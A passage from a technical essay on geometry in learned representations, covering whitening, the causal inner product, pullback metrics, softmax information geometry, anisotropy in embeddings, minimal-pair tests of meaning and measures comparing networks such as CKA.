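A linear change of a model's coordinates therefore leaves whitened distances and cosines unchanged. It can still rotate the whitened coordinates, so the individual axes have no special meaning. Cain recommends whitening as a standard choice of coordinates but does not prove the invariance that justifies it.

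Whitening removes the ambiguity in the previous section's recommender example, where the items $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ had a cosine of 0, 0.8 or $-0.8$ in three models with identical predictions. If the catalogue contains a third item at $(1,0)$, then $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries 1 and $2/3$, and the whitened cosine of the first two items is $(1-1.5)/(1+1.5)=-0.2$. Tripling every item's first coordinate changes the first entry of $\Sigma$ to 9, but the whitened cosine is still $-0.2$.

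But if the third item is at $(0,1)$ instead, the whitened cosine of the first two is $+0.2$, and if there is no third item it is 0. The first two items and the predictions for them are the same in all three cases. Whitening removes the dependence on coordinates but makes the cosine depend on the rest of the dataset. Someone who whitens a reward model's representations has to choose which collection of responses to compute $\Sigma$ from, such as the annotated responses or the policy's current ones, and different choices can give different neighbours.

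Whitening also assumes that a difference matters in proportion to how unusual it is in the data. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so a step along the narrowest direction counts about 49 times as much after whitening as an equal step along the widest. This is harmful if the narrow directions contain mostly noise. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) gives some reason to think they often contain more. It reports that concepts in language models lie away from the dominant directions, and suggests that whitening helps sentence embeddings by amplifying the directions where concepts lie.

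Cain calls $\Sigma$ a covariance but does not subtract the mean first. Subtracting it would also keep whitened distances the same when a constant vector is added to every representation. Whether this is desirable depends on the model. Adding a constant vector to a recommender's item vectors changes its scores. Centring is the natural choice for a language model's output vectors, because adding a constant vector to all of them shifts every word's score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

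Whitening is useless when there are too few data points. Suppose $n=d+1$ points lie in general position in $d$ dimensions, which means that they do not all fit into a flat subspace of lower dimension. Subtract their mean and write the results as the columns of a matrix $X$, so that the covariance is $XX^{\top}/n$. The inner products of the whitened points are then the entries of

$$X^{\top}\left(\tfrac1n XX^{\top}\right)^{-1}X=nI-\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

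where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The equation holds because $X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}X$ is the projection onto the row space of $X$, and with $d+1$ points that space contains every vector whose entries sum to zero. Each whitened point has squared length $n-1$, and any two have inner product $-1$. The squared distance between any two points is therefore $2(n-1)+2=2n$, wherever the points were to begin with.

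For example, the distances between the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,100)$ are 1, 100 and about 100. After whitening, all three are $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. With fewer than $d+1$ points the covariance has no inverse, but its usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, also makes all the distances equal.

This case arises easily because many embeddings have thousands of dimensions. After whitening, two thousand annotated responses in a space of 4,096 dimensions would generally all be equally far apart. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, as *Concepts Whisper* does, and another is to keep only the directions with the largest variance. Both depend on the original coordinates, because $A\Sigma A^{\top}+\tau I$ generally differs from $A(\Sigma+\tau I)A^{\top}$, and a change of coordinates can also change which directions have the largest variance. They therefore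 lose some of the invariance that was the reason for whitening, whereas using more data avoids the problem and keeps the invariance.

Even with plenty of data, a reward model's scores do not determine the whitened distances between its representations, because two reward models can give the same scores without a linear map relating their representations.

### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose an inner product by its effect on concepts. They study language models that predict the next word $y$ after a context $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the context's embedding and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's output vector. For simplicity, they treat tokens as words. As in the recommender, the predictions do not determine an inner product.

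A concept here is something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman. Pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" differ only in this concept. If the concept has a linear representation, the differences between the output vectors in all such pairs point in the same direction, $\bar\gamma_W$. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't be in French and Russian at once.

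A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Estimating it directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead derive a formula from the vocabulary:

1. Write the inner product as $u^{\top}Mv$. Take $d$ mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis, scale each direction to length 1 under this inner product, and make them the columns of a matrix $G$. Then $G^{\top}MG=I$, so $M^{-1}=GG^{\top}$.
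2. A concept $W$ also has a direction $\bar\lambda_W$ among the context embeddings. Moving a context along it makes the concept more likely without affecting separable concepts. It must have a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ and a dot product of zero with the direction of every separable concept. The vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ meets both conditions, so $\bar\lambda_W=M\bar\gamma_W$ up to scale.
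3. Assume that for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$ are uncorrelated whenever $W$ and $Z$ are separable. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Then $G^{\top}M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,MG$ is a diagonal matrix.
4. Since $G^{\top}M=G^{-1}$, inverting that diagonal matrix gives $G^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}G=D$, where $D$ is diagonal with positive entries.
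5. Set $D=I$. Then $GG^{\top}=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, and the inner product is

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v.$$

This is whitening with the vocabulary as the dataset and each word counted once. It has the same invariance, and the argument about concepts gives a reason for choosing this dataset. That reason depends on the assumption in step 3, which is about a list of words, not ordinary text. A rare word fragment counts as much as "the", and a vocabulary with more words from one language would give a different covariance.

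Step 5 is a convention, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Perpendicularity imposes $d(d-1)/2$ conditions on a symmetric matrix with $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, which leaves $d$ numbers undetermined, the diagonal entries of $D$. If gender and language both have linear representations and the pairs differ by equal amounts, "king", "queen", "reine" and "roi" are the corners of a rectangle under every causal inner product. But $D$ determines the rectangle's proportions, and therefore whether "king" is closer to "queen" or to "roi". This is the same freedom to stretch axes as in the recommender, with concepts in place of latent dimensions. Setting $D=I$ gives every concept in the basis the same variance across the vocabulary.

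Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They report linear directions for various concepts and evidence that the inner product reflects the relations between them. They also used directions computed from word pairs to detect concepts in contexts and to steer the model's output. Finally, they checked the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This check does not provide separate support when the context directions come from the formula $\bar\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, because the covariance being checked then equals $\langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle_C$, the same quantity used to test perpendicularity.

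### How much perpendicular concepts prove

Park and colleagues later extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represented a category as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, with the category's members at its corners. They estimated representations for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and Llama 3 models.

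*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the evidence in both papers. It finds that whitened output vectors from a random, untrained matrix show the same geometry as those from a trained one, and that categories made of random words form the same solids as categories of animals. It concludes that the reported results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

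A short calculation supports this objection as far as perpendicularity is concerned. Let $u$ and $v$ be the differences within two randomly chosen word pairs, and let $C$ be the average of $uu^{\top}$. The average of $(u\cdot v)^2$ is the trace of $C^2$, and the average squared length is the trace of $C$. The ratio

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}$$

is therefore an average squared cosine in which longer vectors count more. It is never less than $1/d$, and it equals $1/d$ exactly when $C$ is a multiple of the identity, which is what whitening over the vocabulary achieves. Llama 2 at this size has 4,096 dimensions, so a typical cosine between random differences after whitening is about $1/64$, or 0.016. Whitening thus makes random directions as nearly perpendicular as they can be on average, in any model, trained or not. A small inner product between two concepts is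 weak evidence that the inner product has captured their separability.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) computed the causal inner product for 28 pairs of languages in three models. They acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can itself make directions nearly perpendicular, so they focused on the pairs that were not. In Qwen3-4B, most contrasts that shared no language had inner products near zero, and the larger values followed known relationships between languages. A random matrix would not be expected to produce this pattern, but it could partly reflect shared spelling, and some of the word pairs came from Google Translate.

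The same study found that four languages in a family form a tetrahedron, the three-dimensional simplex. This is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. The study also found that adding a language's direction to the model's internal vectors shifted the log-odds of words in that language but had a limited effect on the generated text.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence for whitening. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break each vector down into a few active features, produced interpretable features when trained on whitened output vectors, such as one that responds to words for kings. The features they produced from unwhitened vectors had no coherent meaning, at least judging by the examples shown. This result does not depend on concepts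 being perpendicular, so the objection from high-dimensional geometry does not directly apply. However, the result does not favor $D=I$ over other choices of $D$, because it compares whitening only with no whitening.

The original method also needs concepts that a single word can change. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They also note that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards as well as in gender. Their alternative takes the differences between a model's internal vectors for contrasting prompts, divides each difference by its length, and adds the results to get the concept's direction. The length can be Euclidean or use the vocabulary's covariance, and they treat the choice as one to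 test by experiment.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a model's internal layers. They look for basic units, which they call atoms, and use the inner product $u^{\top}(BB^{\top})^{-1}v$, where the columns of $B$ are the atoms. This again has the form of whitening, with the atoms as the dataset. If there are as many independent atoms as dimensions, the formula makes any such set perpendicular, for much the same reason that whitening makes a few points equidistant. With more atoms than dimensions, the case that interests Hu and colleagues, the atoms are only approximately perpendicular. The paper assumes that all atoms have the same length, on the grounds that nothing distinguishes one from another, whereas Park and colleagues had no such argument for $D=I$.

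### The pullback metric

Whitening works only when equivalent models differ by a linear map, but in many generative models the differences can be nonlinear. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns a decoder that turns a short latent vector into data such as an image. Another model can bend and stretch the latent space and still generate the same data, as long as its decoder reverses the distortion. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with gene-activity data from cells. Retrained models found similar clusters of cells, but the distances between the clusters changed from one run to the next.

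Their solution is to measure distances between latent points along the data that the decoder produces. The argument has five steps:

1. Two models with decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$ generate the same distribution of data. Both decoders then trace out the same curved surface, or manifold, in the space of possible data.
2. The map $f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$ takes each latent point of the first model to the latent point of the second that decodes to the same data. It is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
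3. The length of a latent curve $c(t)$ is defined as the length of the decoded curve, $\int\lVert\tfrac{d}{dt}f(c(t))\rVert\,dt$. This rule for measuring lengths is the pullback metric.
4. A curve in the first latent space and its translation into the second decode to the same curve, so they have the same length. The map between the two spaces is therefore an isometry, a map that preserves lengths and angles.
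5. The geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest curve joining them. Because the two models agree on the length of every curve, they agree on this distance too.

A one-dimensional example shows how distance along the data can differ from ordinary latent distance. The data lie on a semicircle of radius 1, with three points at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. In the first model the latent variable is the angle in radians, so the latent values are 0, 1.57 and 3.14, and the middle point is equally far from both ends. In the second model a latent value $u$ between 0 and 1 decodes to the angle $\pi(u+u^2)/2$. The latent values are now 0, 0.618 and 1, so the middle point is closer in latent distance to the last point than to the first. The middle point is 1.57 from each end along the semicircle in both models. The two ends are 3.14 apart along the semicircle, although a straight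 line between them has length 2.

The theorem has four assumptions about smooth decoders. The latent space must be closed and bounded, and no two latent points may decode to the same data. A small step in any latent direction must change the output, and all the decoders must produce the same manifold. Diffusion models and normalizing flows satisfy these conditions, according to Syrota and colleagues, but an ordinary variational autoencoder can decode two latent points to the same output. The theorem also applies only to models that generate exactly the same distribution, and models from two real training runs almost never do.

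### Flat manifolds and Euclidean distance

Syrota and colleagues also argue that Euclidean distances between latent points are identifiable only if the manifold is flat. If these distances equal the geodesic distances, the pullback metric is the same at every latent point, and a surface with a constant metric has no curvature. The Earth's surface is curved, so no flat map of it gives all distances correctly. A cylinder is flat in this sense because it unrolls without stretching.

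This argument assumes that the Euclidean distance must agree with the pullback metric. The weaker requirement that Euclidean distances be the same in every equivalent model does not imply that the manifold is flat. Suppose the only allowed decoders are one that maps a disc onto a curved manifold and the versions of it that rotate the disc first. Any two of these models differ only by a rotation of the disc, so they give the same Euclidean latent distances. Restricting the family of decoders can therefore make Euclidean distances identifiable without making the manifold flat, but those distances would not measure lengths in the data.

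Flatness is also not enough to determine Euclidean latent distances when the decoder is flexible. The semicircle can be straightened without stretching, but the two models above still gave different Euclidean distances. The paper's practical conclusion holds for general neural networks, which can bend the latent space freely. Their Euclidean latent distances depend on the training run, and geodesic distances are the natural alternative.

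### The retraining experiment

Syrota and colleagues tested whether geodesic distances are more stable than Euclidean ones across training runs. They trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured both distances for the same 100 random pairs of test images in each model. For each pair, they computed each distance's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean.

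They did this for two datasets. The first contained three classes of handwritten digits from MNIST, with a two-dimensional latent space and a decoder that satisfied all the assumptions. The second was CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities' faces, with 64 latent dimensions and an ordinary decoder that might send different latent points to the same image. On both datasets the geodesic distances had a lower average coefficient of variation, with t-statistics of $-8.64$ for MNIST and $-22.33$ for CelebA.

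The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for both tests because its null hypothesis is unusual. Researchers normally take as the null hypothesis that the effect they hope to find is absent, so a small p-value counts against that hypothesis and a p-value of 1.00 means the test found nothing. Syrota and colleagues instead took as their null hypothesis the effect they hoped to find, that geodesic distances vary less. Their p-value of 1.00 means only that the data give no reason to reject this hypothesis, which is not strong evidence for it.

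The t-statistics support the paper's conclusion, though the test as described does not establish it. A t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and the negative sign means that the average was lower for geodesic distances. Under the usual null hypothesis, that geodesic distances vary at least as much as Euclidean ones, a t-statistic of $-8.64$ would give a one-sided p-value below one in a billion.

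That p-value would still exaggerate the certainty, because the 100 pairs are not independent. They all come from the same 30 models, so one unusual training run can affect every pair. The t-statistics also do not give the size of the reduction in a form practitioners could use.

Some of the instability in Euclidean distances may be harmless. If one model's latent space is twice as large as another's, every Euclidean distance doubles and the coefficients of variation rise, but each image keeps the same nearest neighbours. Geodesic distances avoid this variation because their scale comes from the images. Comparing neighbour rankings across the 30 models would show how much of the improvement in stability matters for search.

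Stability alone does not make a distance useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 1 between any two different points, which is perfectly identifiable but nearly worthless. Their experiment did not test whether geodesic distances match anyone's judgement of similarity. Geodesic distances also take more computation, because each one requires an iterative search for the shortest curve.

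### Measuring a language model by its predictions

A similar approach is possible for language models, with predicted probabilities in place of images. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a group that includes all three authors of the causal inner product, argue that two context embeddings should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. They measure the difference between predictions by the KL divergence. For a small change $\delta$ in the context embedding $\lambda$,

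$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\lambda\,\Vert\,P_{\lambda+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\gamma)\,\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the output vectors when each word counts according to its predicted probability in that context.

The causal inner product gives a change $\delta$ in the context embedding the squared length $\delta^{\top}\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\delta$. The covariance counts every word equally, so this is the special case for a context in which all words are equally likely, as when $\lambda=0$. In real contexts only a few words are likely. After "He is my", for example, differences between words such as "father" and "friend" matter much more than differences between words that could not follow. A single matrix therefore cannot give the appropriate inner product in every context.

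Park and colleagues conclude that a flat geometry is not enough, partly because there are two natural ways to find a midpoint between two contexts. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.19, and another swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin". At the midpoint of the straight line between their embeddings, "the" has a probability of 0.52 and each city has 0.24. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.19 for "the" and 0.405 for each city. The embedding midpoint gives more weight to words that are plausible in both contexts, while averaging the probabilities keeps words that are likely in either one. In experiments with an image-and-caption model, the embedding halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of black-and-white dogs.

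The distinction matters when steering a model. The usual method takes a linear probe, a vector whose dot product with the embedding predicts a concept, and adds it to the embedding. Park and colleagues instead add the probe to the average output vector that the embedding predicts, then find the embedding that corresponds to the result. They prove that, when a solution exists, this method reaches a chosen probe value with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains". The usual method moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while the new method moved it directly between the verb forms. The theorem takes the probe as given, so a poor probe still gives poor results.

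The KL divergence is not a metric, because it can change when the two distributions are swapped, but its local form gives lengths of curves in the same way as the pullback metric. This construction is much less informative for a reward model, because the output is a single score. The length of a step is the size of the change in the score, which is again the pseudometric $|w\cdot(h-h')|$. A developer who wants to distinguish responses with equal scores has to choose something else to measure.

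### Whether the choice has only moved

Arguably, none of these methods removes the arbitrary choice. Whitening requires the user to choose a dataset. The causal inner product requires a set of concepts, a vocabulary and a value for $D$, and the pullback metric requires a distance in the space of observations. Syrota and colleagues themselves ask whether they have replaced one difficult problem with another.

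They reply that most data have units of measurement, which make it easier to choose a distance between observations than between latent points. But text has no obvious units, and even when data have units, they do not always determine which points are closer. Suppose two people differ by 0.2 metres in height and two others by 1 kilogram in weight. The first pair is closer if we record height in metres, and the second if we record it in centimetres.

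Syrota and colleagues also point out that their method uses the observation distance only for very small steps. This is an advantage for images. Once a thin line has moved sideways by more than its own width, the direct pixel distance between the old and new images stops growing, but the length of the path through the intermediate images continues to grow. Even over small steps, though, pixel distance gives a change in background lighting more weight than a slight change in a person's expression.

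Their strongest point is that others can inspect an explicit choice. A user who whitens can repeat the calculation with a second dataset and see which neighbours change, and a user of the pullback metric can try another observation distance. In the debate over the causal inner product, for example, Park and colleagues had stated their formula and its assumptions, so critics could apply the formula to an untrained matrix, and Marinov and colleagues could then look for patterns that whitening alone would not produce.

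## How to inspect the similarities a model uses

A user can compute distances with an explicit formula but still has to test what affects them. Statistics on the shape of the embedding space show whether a few directions dominate the cosine similarities. Editing sentences shows whether a similarity changes when the meaning does. Comparing two networks shows whether they arrange the same inputs alike, and projections onto the reward head show which parts of a reward model raise or lower a score.

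### Whether a few directions control the cosines

Anisotropy, the concentration of embeddings along a few directions, inflates most cosine similarities. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0. Adding the same component of length 3, perpendicular to both, gives $(1,0,3)$ and $(0,1,3)$. Their inner product is 9 and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.9. A user might think the vectors are nearly identical, although they share only a component that every other vector in the collection may also have.

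If the extra component is the same in every vector and the remaining parts all have length 1, the inflation does not change the ranking, because a pair whose cosine was $s$ now has cosine $(s+9)/10$. The ranking can get worse when the large component varies. Suppose the first two coordinates describe a text's topic, the query is at $(1,0,3)$, document A is at $(1,0,1)$ and document B is at $(0,1,3)$. A has the same topic as the query and B has a different one, but B ranks higher, with a cosine of 0.90 compared with 0.89 for A. The third coordinate is a dominant dimension, which means it accounts for much of the variation between vectors and so has a large influence on the cosine.

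Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when this matters in practice by computing nineteen similarity measures on embeddings from nineteen models, ranging from small sentence encoders to 7-billion-parameter language models. The seven datasets contained English sentence pairs: three had graded similarity ratings, two had labels for paraphrases, and two had labels for whether one sentence implies the other. The score was the rank correlation between the computed similarity and the label.

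Parupudi called a model crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the total variance. On average, the best alternative measure improved on cosine by 0.055 for the nine crowded models and by only 0.001 for the other ten. The table gives some individual results.

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Average cosine of random pairs | Best alternative's gain over cosine |
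|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.411 | 0.996 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.572 | 0.067 |
| ELECTRA | 0.101 | 0.907 | 0.060 |
| RoBERTa | 0.084 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.005 | 0.415 | 0.004 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.004 | 0.051 | −0.001 |

Across the nineteen models, the largest coordinate's share of variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain over cosine. The relationship also held within the crowded group alone, so it does not depend on where Parupudi set the boundary between crowded and well-spread models. Training with a cosine objective usually spreads the vectors out, but the shape of the space predicted the gain better than the training method did. Other measures beat cosine on E5-Mistral, which is crowded despite such training, but not on multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it.

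The measures that did best on crowded models limit the influence of any one coordinate. The most successful ranks each vector's coordinates and correlates the ranks, so a coordinate a thousand times larger than the others counts only as the largest. It gained 0.053 on average. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences, gained 0.028. If one vector differs from the query by 3 in a single coordinate and another differs by 1 in each of five, the first is closer by Manhattan distance (3 versus 5), but the second is closer by Euclidean distance (2.24 versus 3).

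To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the ten directions of largest variance from each model's embeddings. On the crowded models, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87 per cent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 per cent. On the well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions carried useful information in these models. The results are good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem on the crowded models, but Parupudi notes that removing a direction also removes whatever else it encodes.

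A high average cosine is a poor warning sign by comparison. Random pairs have an average cosine of 0.70 in E5-large, higher than in Qwen2.5-7B, but E5-large is among the well-spread models, where switching measures brings almost no improvement. This fits the worked example, because a component that is the same in every vector adds no variance and does little harm to rankings.

Unlike cosine, Manhattan distance and the rank-based measure treat the individual coordinates as meaningful. Rotating the space leaves every cosine unchanged, but a rotation by 45 degrees turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.71,0.71)$ and raises its Manhattan length from 1 to 1.41. The alternative measures also do not make a crowded model as good as a well-spread one. A gain of 0.055 on 0.324 gives 0.379, still far below the average of 0.602 that cosine reached on the well-spread models. Most of the crowded models were plain language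 models, the usual starting point for reward models, but Parupudi did not test any reward models.

Hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others, can also distort a search. To find them, a developer counts how many lists of $k$ nearest neighbours each point appears in. The average count is always $k$, because the $n$ points have $n$ lists, which contain $nk$ entries. With $k=10$, a point that appears in 500 lists is a hub.

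Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. For a point $x$ and data with mean $\mu$, the average squared distance from $x$ to the data is

$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2+\text{total variance},$$

so a central point is closer to everything on average. Put ten documents at distance 1 from the origin along ten perpendicular axes, and an eleventh at the origin. The ten are 1.41 apart from each other but only 1 from the eleventh, which is therefore the nearest neighbour of all of them. In spaces with many dimensions the distances between unrelated points are often nearly equal, and a small advantage in centrality can then decide many neighbour lists.

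In a search system, a hub appears in the results of unrelated queries. Some hubs belong there, such as a general introduction that is relevant to many questions. A developer can use high counts to choose which items to read, but has to read them to judge whether the similarity is wrong.

### Whether the similarity follows meaning

The simplest test of behaviour is to read the nearest neighbours of some inputs. This uses the data that the system will search, and it can reveal errors nobody thought to test for, such as documents grouped by their formatting. But nearest neighbours usually share a topic, so a list can look sensible even when the similarity doesn't reflect a distinction that matters to the user. When only a few inputs are checked, it is also easy to choose ones that give good results.

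To test one distinction with a minimal pair, the tester changes a single property of a sentence, such as negation, a number or who did what to whom, and measures how far the embedding moves. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used SONAR, a sentence encoder, to compare two long sentences about a grant programme, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their cosine was 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98.

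*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) shows that the usual test behind such examples, which have led many people to conclude that embeddings cannot represent negation, confuses meaning with wording. Reversing an instruction typically changes one word, while restating it faithfully changes most of them. Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. It averaged about 0.72 between an instruction and its natural reversal, but only 0.06 between an instruction and a full restatement. If cosine similarity responds to wording at all, reversals will look more similar to the original than restatements do.

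Frias separated the influence of meaning from that of wording by writing four variants of each instruction. Two kept its meaning and two reversed it. In each case, one variant stayed close to the original wording and the other moved far from it. The test used 80 sentence pairs across two tasks. Frias measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every pair with opposite meanings has a higher cosine than every pair with the same meaning.

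| Comparison | AUROC across nine encoder configurations |
|---|---|
| Reversals in similar words against restatements in different words | 0 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.04 in all |
| Same pairs and their counterparts, with word overlap held fixed | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| Two strongest encoders, reversal against paraphrase at high overlap | 0.79 to 0.90 |

The strongest encoders therefore distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when both change the wording equally. But real inputs are not matched in this way. The best cosine threshold for similarly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best one for differently worded pairs, so a single threshold cannot suit both.

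Frias also examined a deployed check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" (cosine 0.96). Much of this failure came from the threshold, since the check flagged only rewrites with a cosine below 0.60 and every harmful one scored at least 0.83. But a better threshold would not have fixed the check, because even with one tuned on the test data, the average of its accuracy on harmful rewrites and its accuracy on harmless ones was at most 0.58.

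The same check ordered changes of quantity, and changes from "must" to "should", almost entirely backwards. The AUROC for weakened obligations was 0 on one set and 0.125 on another, compared with about 0.44 for negation. Frias considers quantity and obligation more dangerous blind spots than negation. However, these test sets were not matched for word overlap, so the ranking may partly reflect how few words each kind of edit changes. The study is also small, with ten pairs in each cell. One person labelled all the pairs, and the sentences are mostly short instructions.

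*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, avoids the overlap problem by comparing sentences across languages. Each test starts with an English sentence and its translation. A program converts the English sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, makes one edit to the graph and generates a new English sentence from it. The model passes if the translation has a higher cosine similarity to the original than to the edited sentence. Neither English sentence shares many words with the translation, so matching words does not help. The table shows the accuracy of three of the seventeen models, averaged over the translations in a 200-language dataset. Guessing gives 0.5.

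| Model | Negation | Swapped roles | Antonym | More general word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | 0.945 | 0.882 | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| LaBSE | 0.896 | 0.903 | 0.884 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.880 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

Negation was the easiest edit for the models on average, though not for LaBSE, a model built to match translations. On another of the study's datasets, accuracy was 16 per cent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, even though the edit still changed only one sentence. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the 8-billion-parameter version still scored below LaBSE, which has fewer than 600 million parameters.

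These accuracies may be too high, because the program rewrites the whole sentence when it makes its edit. In one example of swapped roles, the sentence also lost its reference to the Milky Way. Michail and colleagues inspected 200 pairs from each dataset and judged that nearly all contained the intended change, but a model could still prefer the original because of unintended changes. Passing the original through the same program without an edit would show how much those other changes matter. Another control could test the effect of word position. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that some models react strongly to position, so an inserted "not" may move an embedding partly by shifting every word after it.

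An embedding can fail a minimal-pair test and still contain the information being tested. In a model that matches images with captions, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of a concept from the embedding of "not" followed by that concept. The difference was about 31 per cent as long as an embedding, and it pointed in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. The embeddings therefore encode negation consistently, but their dot product with an image's embedding barely reflects it. The problem may be harder in models for sound. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound in a query moved one model's embedding only 0.12 times as far as replacing the sound with a different one.

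If an embedding contains the information, a developer may be able to recover it with a different similarity measure or a small trained layer. Otherwise, only a different encoder will help.

### Whether two networks arrange inputs alike

A developer who retrains a model may want to know whether the new embeddings have the same structure as the old ones. The coordinates of the two networks do not correspond, so comparing them one by one is meaningless. The standard measures instead compare how the two networks represent the same $n$ inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of representations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted.

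- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two inputs in each network, then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank.
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Nielsen and colleagues used, pairs weighted sums of $X$'s columns with weighted sums of $Y$'s columns so that each pair correlates as strongly as possible and is uncorrelated with the earlier pairs.
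- Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the inner products between inputs in the two networks:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each measure ignores certain transformations, in the sense that applying them to one network does not change the score.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Adding a constant vector | Any invertible linear map |
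|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance and ranks | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Does not ignore |
| RSA with cosine and ranks | Ignores | Ignores | Does not ignore | Does not ignore |
| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Does not ignore |

The last column matters because an invertible map can leave a model's predictions unchanged. Suppose one network places four inputs at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and another triples the first coordinate. Both canonical correlations are 1, but the CKA is only 0.78, even if the second network's next layer undoes the tripling and the two networks make identical predictions. CKA thus assumes that Euclidean inner products are meaningful in each network, the kind of assumption a user might have hoped to test with it.

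Writing CKA in terms of principal components shows what the assumption does. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th component and $u_i$ the inputs' scores on that component, scaled to length 1. Let $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

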